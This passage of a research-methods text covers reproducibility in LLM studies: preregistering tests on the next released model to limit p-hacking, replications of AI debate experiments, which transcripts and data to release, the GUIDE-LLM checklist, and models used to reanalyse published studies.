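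*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models respond to misleading persuasion, reports that both of its registered hypotheses failed. The first was that a model's stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. The second was that a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, would predict correct answers better than stated confidence does. It did so by only 0.06, which could have been chance. The researchers also noticed that their measures responded to different parts of the user's message, and they built the rest of the paper on that observation. They label nearly all of this work exploratory, apart from two later studies that they registered separately.

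Publishing the code, which some machine-learning researchers consider enough, lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show how many versions the original researchers tried before settling on it. Reviewers could test other versions themselves, but few have the time or money, and the original researchers already know what they tried.

### Testing on the next model released

A researcher can tune an experiment only on models that already exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose running the final test on a model that nobody has used yet. Researchers develop the experiment on current models, register the full procedure with a rule for which future models qualify, wait, and then run it on the first one that does. ("P-hacking" means trying analyses until one is statistically significant.)

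The rule for choosing a model has to be clear enough for an outsider to apply. It can name the model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable replies. It also has to specify what happens if a company releases an entirely new family or if the chosen model fails too often. In their own experiment, Thomas and colleagues disqualified any model that gave unusable replies more than half the time.

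They tested the idea on 20 models from four companies, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so any AI labels were presumably wrong. In the other, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, but a dishonest researcher might want to show that an intervention had reduced people's eating.

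Thomas and colleagues ran the same 11 configurations on every model. Some had neutral prompts, some hinted at the desired answer, and some changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. They counted a configuration as hacked if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether it also met the same threshold on the next model released.

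| Task | Hacked results | Failed on the next model | Still worked on the next model | Share of all usable results above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 26% | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 27% | 24% |

The protocol would therefore have blocked about 73% of the hacked results. The last column, calculated from the individual results that Thomas and colleagues publish, helps to interpret this figure. On the food diaries, any given configuration had a 24% chance of passing the threshold. Configurations that had worked on the previous model passed 27% of the time, so the dishonest researcher would have gained almost nothing by searching. On the peer reviews, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, which suggests that some of the advantage carried over, although only six results carried over.

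Most of the hacked results were also modest. With 100 diary pairs, a result has to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. The study therefore mainly shows that small biases often don't carry over to the next model, and is weaker evidence about a prompt that someone has worked hard to optimise. Thomas and colleagues did test two cleverer strategies: registering the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, and registering the one that had worked most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of the hacks, and at least half when they considered each company's models separately, though some of these groups were very small.

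They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had worked on GPT 5.4, the model released just before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models, which is a small mismatch with the plan. This doesn't weaken the result, because the five configurations that had worked on GPT 5.3 Chat, the newest of the other pilot models, all failed on Grok 4.20.

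A protocol is of little use if it also hides real effects. To check for this, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on a fresh sample.

Waiting for a newer model doesn't offer the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who had not committed to one configuration could have searched them again. Someone might also register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. AsPredicted guards against this by looking for near-duplicate plans, and OSF does so by making plans public after a delay.

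The most obvious drawback is the wait for a qualifying model. For someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait was about ten days and the average about two weeks. Limiting the study to one company's models would usually make the wait longer.

In a debate study, a new judge model may also be stronger than the debaters, and the study would then no longer test whether debate helps a weaker judge. The physics researcher could require the new judge to answer fewer pilot questions correctly than the debaters do, and wait for the next release if it doesn't meet that requirement. She would have to replace the exact judge version in her plan with this rule.

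A failure on the new judge would be hard to interpret by itself. The original gain may have come from tuning, or debate may help the old judge but not the new one. Running the 500 new questions on both judges would help distinguish these explanations. If neither judge shows a gain, the pilot result was probably luck. If only the old judge does, the gain may be real or may come from a prompt that exploits that judge's quirks, but either way she should not claim that it applies to other models.

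## Sharing transcripts, code and data so that others can check the result

Readers can check a debate study by recalculating its numbers from the saved transcripts and verdicts, by rerunning the same debates, or by testing the finding on other models. Each check needs different materials, and a result that doesn't match the original means something different in each case.

| Check | What stays the same | What is new | What a different result may mean |
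|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Saved outputs and analysis code | Nothing but the person doing it | A mistake or a missing file |
| Rerun | Questions, prompts, settings and named models | The text the models write | Chance, or a change in a model |
| Replication on new models | Questions and debate format | The models | The finding was luck, or it holds only for some models |

Recalculating the physics study's result from the original data must give exactly 96 correct verdicts out of 128, but rerunning the experiment may give a different number. Suppose the judge is always right on 64 questions, always wrong on 16, and right two-thirds of the time on the other 48. It will average 96 correct verdicts, but two runs can differ by nine, which is more than debate's eight-question lead over direct answering. A rerun that gives 88 therefore doesn't show that the researcher made a mistake.

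### What gets in the way of a rerun

Shared materials are often incomplete. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the published results.

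Companies also withdraw old models, and they can update a model without changing its name. OpenAI supplies a fingerprint that helps users notice when its system has changed, but they can't use it to restore the old system. Companies can remove settings too. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that GPT-5 no longer lets users set the temperature, so researchers can't use it to carry out a plan that specifies temperature 0.

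Even where temperature 0 is available, it doesn't guarantee the same text on every run. At that setting the software always picks the most probable token, but graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from run to run. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one is picked. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. If these differences altered one token in 1,000, about 70% of debates with six turns of 150 words (about 1,200 tokens) would contain at least one change, and all the text after it could differ.

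Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model, one whose files anyone can download, as a baseline. Other researchers can then run the same files years later, although the outputs may still vary. Researchers who can't run the old model can replicate the study on a new one, but a different result is then harder to interpret.

### A rerun for $60

Khan and colleagues published the code for their 2024 debate study, including a script for a small version of the experiment. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran this small version in about four hours for around $60. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, and each protocol covered 40 questions.

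| Protocol | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No story and no arguments | 16 |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 13 |
| Consultant defends the right answer | 39 |
| Debate | 33 |
| Debate in which the judge asks questions | 30 |
| Judge reads the story | 34 |

Debate again did much better than no arguments. Its accuracy was 82.5%, with an interval from 68% to 91%, which includes the 76% that Khan and colleagues reported for model judges. But this was not an exact rerun, because the original debaters picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments and Fleming's debaters wrote only one. A difference of three questions out of 40 is too small to support Fleming's suggestion that letting the judge ask questions may help only when the debaters are more persuasive.

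Fleming reports an average accuracy of 57.5% for consultancy, based on 46 correct answers. But the two consultancy rows add up to 52 out of 80, or 65%, so debate's lead over consultancy is 17.5 points rather than 25. Readers can find and correct this mistake only because Fleming published the counts for each protocol as well as the average.

### What to release

A debate study should release enough for readers to check each step between a model's reply and a published number.

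| Material | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every transcript, including failed runs | Whether leaving out failures favoured one condition |
| All prompts, word for word | Whether every condition had equally careful instructions |
| Exact model versions, settings and dates | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| The judge's complete replies | Whether the software extracted the verdicts correctly |
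| Each coder's codes before discussion | How closely the coders agreed |
| The codebook | Whether new coders reach the same codes |
| Analysis scripts | How each number follows from the data |
| A log of departures from the plan | Which choices the researchers made later |

(Even a complete release covers only the final experiment, so it doesn't replace preregistration.)

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of model judges, comes with every judge reply, the model version and a fingerprint of the code. A script scores each reply again from its raw text, compares the result with the stored score, and regenerates the numbers and tables of the main study. For a separate case study, the release includes the labels from before and after the researchers settled disagreements. The timestamps for the research plan are weaker evidence, because the researchers recorded the plan in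 a private repository and outsiders can't verify the published list of times.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) publishes all the judges' verdicts, the analysis code, the preregistration and a record of deviations, but not the user conversations that the judges evaluated, which come from another public dataset. Readers can regenerate every number in the paper from the published files. To check whether a particular verdict was reasonable, they have to look up the conversation in the original dataset.

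### One row per turn

A debate has several turns and may have several verdicts, so it's easier to store the data in a few tables linked by a debate ID number than in a single large spreadsheet.

| Table | One row for each | Main columns |
|---|---|---|
| Debates | Debate, consultancy session or direct answer | Debate ID, question, condition, correct answer, models, prompt version, date, completed or failed |
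| Turns | Turn | Debate ID, turn number, speaker, answer defended, full text |
| Verdicts | Reading by a judge | Debate ID, judge, order of the answers, full reply, extracted verdict |
| Codes | Label that one coder gives one turn | Debate ID, turn number, coder, code, before or after discussion |

The ice cube debate has one row in the debates table, six in the turns table and one in the verdicts table, or two verdict rows if the judge reads the debate in both orders. A debate that crashed after four turns keeps its four rows in the turns table, and its row in the debates table records the failure.

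Separate tables also prevent the common mistake of giving longer debates more weight when calculating accuracy. Suppose half of the debates have six turns and half have two, and the judge is right in 60% of the long ones and 90% of the short ones. Accuracy is 75%. If the researcher had copied each verdict onto every turn of its debate and averaged over turns, each long debate would count three times as much as a short one, and the result would be 67.5%.

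*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, proposes a similar structure. It adds an evidence table, which links each quotation to its source and to the debate that used it, and stores the judge's reasons with the verdict. In a reading test, the evidence table would let others check whether debaters quoted the story accurately. Liu and colleagues also want researchers to record the judge's expertise and each speaker's position in the debate. These columns would let later researchers test whether judges give too much weight to whatever they read first, even if the original researchers did not study this.

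### One vote short

Feuerriegel and colleagues published their checklist, GUIDE-LLM, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026. They developed it through a Delphi study, in which experts independently rate proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds. A core team of ten wrote 29 candidate items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include) and commented on the wording. The core team then dropped the item on environmental impact and merged others, which left 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted on whether to include each item. Under the preregistered rule, an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included, and 14 passed.

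| Area | Items and share of votes to include |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the model was for (97.5%); how automated the work was (73.8%) |
| Model | Name, version and date (100%); settings and number of runs (93.8%); means of access (85.0%); customization (83.8%); memory between sessions (78.8%) |
| Prompts | Exact prompts (98.8%); system-wide instructions (87.5%) |
| Data | Handling of personal or sensitive data (75.0%) |
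| Validation | Human checks of outputs (85.0%); processing of outputs (77.5%) |
| Reproducibility | Code for the model calls (85.0%) |
| Competing interests | Funding and other ties (72.5%) |

Conversation transcripts fell one vote short, with 53 of 80 votes (66.2%), and are now on a list of eight optional items, along with the risk that the model saw the test material in training. A slightly different panel could have reversed the result. Twelve of the 80 experts had joined only for the second round, a departure from the registered plan that was meant to improve geographic representation.

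Several experts told the organisers informally that they had voted against useful items because those items applied only to some studies. This makes sense for a general checklist. A researcher who uses a model to label a million social media posts has no conversation to publish, and the labels and prompts are more useful to share.

In a debate study, though, the transcripts are the data. A researcher could complete all 14 items and still share only prompts, settings and code that calls a withdrawn model. Readers couldn't then find out what the debaters wrote, because even a perfect rerun would produce new debates.

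Accuracy figures can also hide problems that are obvious in the transcripts. Suppose that in 20 of the 128 physics debates, the debater assigned the wrong answer agrees with its opponent in its first turn. The judge is right in all 20, but has no disagreement to judge. In the other 108 debates it is right 76 times, or 70%, compared with 75% overall. Without the transcripts, readers could not tell that these concessions had raised the overall accuracy.

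### A stronger rule in software engineering

Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, come closer to requiring transcripts. Their eight guidelines separate what researchers must do from what they should do. Researchers must report the model version, the settings they chose and the date of the study, and they must publish all prompts unless confidentiality prevents it. They should also publish full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. If they don't follow a "should" recommendation and this could weaken the study, they are expected to explain why.

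Sharing the logs becomes a "must" in studies that observe how people use models, unless the logs would identify participants or reveal confidential information. It remains a "should" in studies where models act as judges or simulated participants over several turns, which are the closest match to a debate study. Under these guidelines, a debate researcher would normally publish the transcripts or give a reason for not doing so, whereas GUIDE-LLM makes them optional.

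Baltes and colleagues compare the logs to interview transcripts, because a model, like a person, may answer the same question differently two months later. They also distinguish the conversation from the record of what a model did in the background, such as searching files or running a program. If debaters can use tools, a study needs to share both so that readers can tell whether a debater found a quotation in the source or made it up.

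They say that missing details usually call for a minor revision rather than rejection, and that reviewers shouldn't demand the impossible, such as the hidden instructions of a commercial product. Debate researchers can rarely claim that sharing transcripts is impossible, because their own software had to collect the text to show it to the judge.

### Reasons to hold something back

Privacy is a good reason to withhold transcripts when people take part in the debates. Removing names and identification numbers doesn't make a transcript anonymous if a participant mentioned an employer or an illness. Participants may also have agreed to take part in the study but not to have what they wrote published. Baltes and colleagues advise replacing personal details with placeholders and marking every change. Debates between two models contain no participants' words, so privacy is seldom a reason to withhold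 them.

The time needed to share transcripts depends on how much checking the text needs. A thousand debates of 900 words each take up only a few megabytes, but someone reading at 240 words a minute would need more than 60 hours to check them all for personal details. If that takes too long, the researcher can check and publish a random sample. Examples that the researcher picks by hand are less useful, because they may be the best debates.

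Publishing questions with their answers can spoil them for later studies, because companies may train models on them. Researchers can keep some questions private for future tests, or give the full set only to people who request access. Either choice makes the original result harder to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish everything for most questions and only the verdicts for the rest.

Some material is unsuitable for open release because it belongs to someone else or could do harm. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* links to the regulatory documents in its case study and gives a digital fingerprint of each file, so readers can confirm that they have the same version. The same method would work for copyrighted stories in a reading test, as long as the links last. If a persuasion study has produced hundreds of effective arguments for a conspiracy theory, it is safer to share them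 only with other researchers.

### What recent studies make public

Elasky and colleagues describe a package of code, prompts, saved outputs, a record of each run, checksums and the scripts behind the figures and tables. They supplied it anonymously for review and promised a public copy with the final version. Saved outputs would let a reader recalculate every score without paying for new model calls, and try other measures, such as plain accuracy instead of macro-F1. If the outputs include failed runs, the reader could also test whether excluding questions changed the gain from debate.

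For their study with human judges, Liu and colleagues release the analysis code and the participants' responses, with identifying details removed. They also publish the codebook, the full questionnaire and an account of exclusions. Others could use these materials to repeat the statistical tests, but they would also need each coder's original labels to recalculate the agreement between coders.

Carro and colleagues state that the data and code for all their experiments are public. Readers could calculate the comparison between debate and consultancy directly from data with one row per participant, instead of working backwards from percentages. They would also need the excluded responses to find out whether the attention checks removed more people from one condition than another.

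Khan and colleagues released their code, 6,476 human judgments, and a website for reading the debates. Anyone can therefore read a debate alongside the judge's decision, or label the transcripts for something the original team didn't study.

Persuasion researchers share similar materials. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues' repository for *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* has separate folders for the raw data, the messages that GPT-4 and human experts wrote, and the analysis code, as well as the final dataset. Readers can compare the raw and final data to check which responses the researchers removed, and they can use the messages to run the experiment again on new participants. For the 2026 experiments with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also deposited their repository in Zenodo, a research archive that keeps a copy even if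 the owner later changes or deletes the original.

### Can a model do the checking?

Few people have time to recalculate other researchers' results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do it. For each of 180 published studies in psychology, economics and political science, Claude Opus 4.7 received the paper, the data and one claim to test. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five times per study, with instructions not to copy results from the paper.

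Claude failed to produce a usable estimate for 11 of the 180 studies. For the other 169, the researchers compared its average effect with the published one using Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They also repeated the test with two other models and compared Claude with human analysts on 82 of the studies.

| Who reanalysed the data | Same conclusion | Effect within 0.05 | Effect within 0.20 |
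|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 34% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 83% | 31% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, on the 82 studies | 95% | 40% | 65% |
| People, on the same 82 studies | 83% | 28% | 66% |

For some of the studies, the original data were unavailable and the model analysed data from a later replication, which would give a different number even with a perfect analysis. The low figures therefore don't mean that three-quarters of the studies were wrong.

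The last comparison also does not show that the model was better than people. The human analysts could choose their own methods, while the model was given the paper and asked to test its claim. The model's estimates correlated moderately with the published effects (0.46) but hardly at all with the human reanalyses (0.11). Agreement on the conclusion is also an easy test, because a program that always answered "the data support the claim" would do very well on it. Removing the methods section did not change the 24%, and providing only the abstract lowered it to 22%. The model therefore made little use of the description of the original analysis, which a close reproduction should follow.

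Holtdirk and colleagues recommend using such models for screening rather than to replace expert judgment. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* that AI-assisted teams assessed reproducibility better than AI-led teams, but no better than human-only teams.

Debate studies should be easier to check automatically than most of these 180, because the main result is often a simple count. Before publishing, the physics researcher could give a model only her files and ask it for the judge's accuracy after debate. If it returns 80% instead of 75%, it has probably left out the eight debates without a verdict, and she needs to state in the files that they count as wrong.
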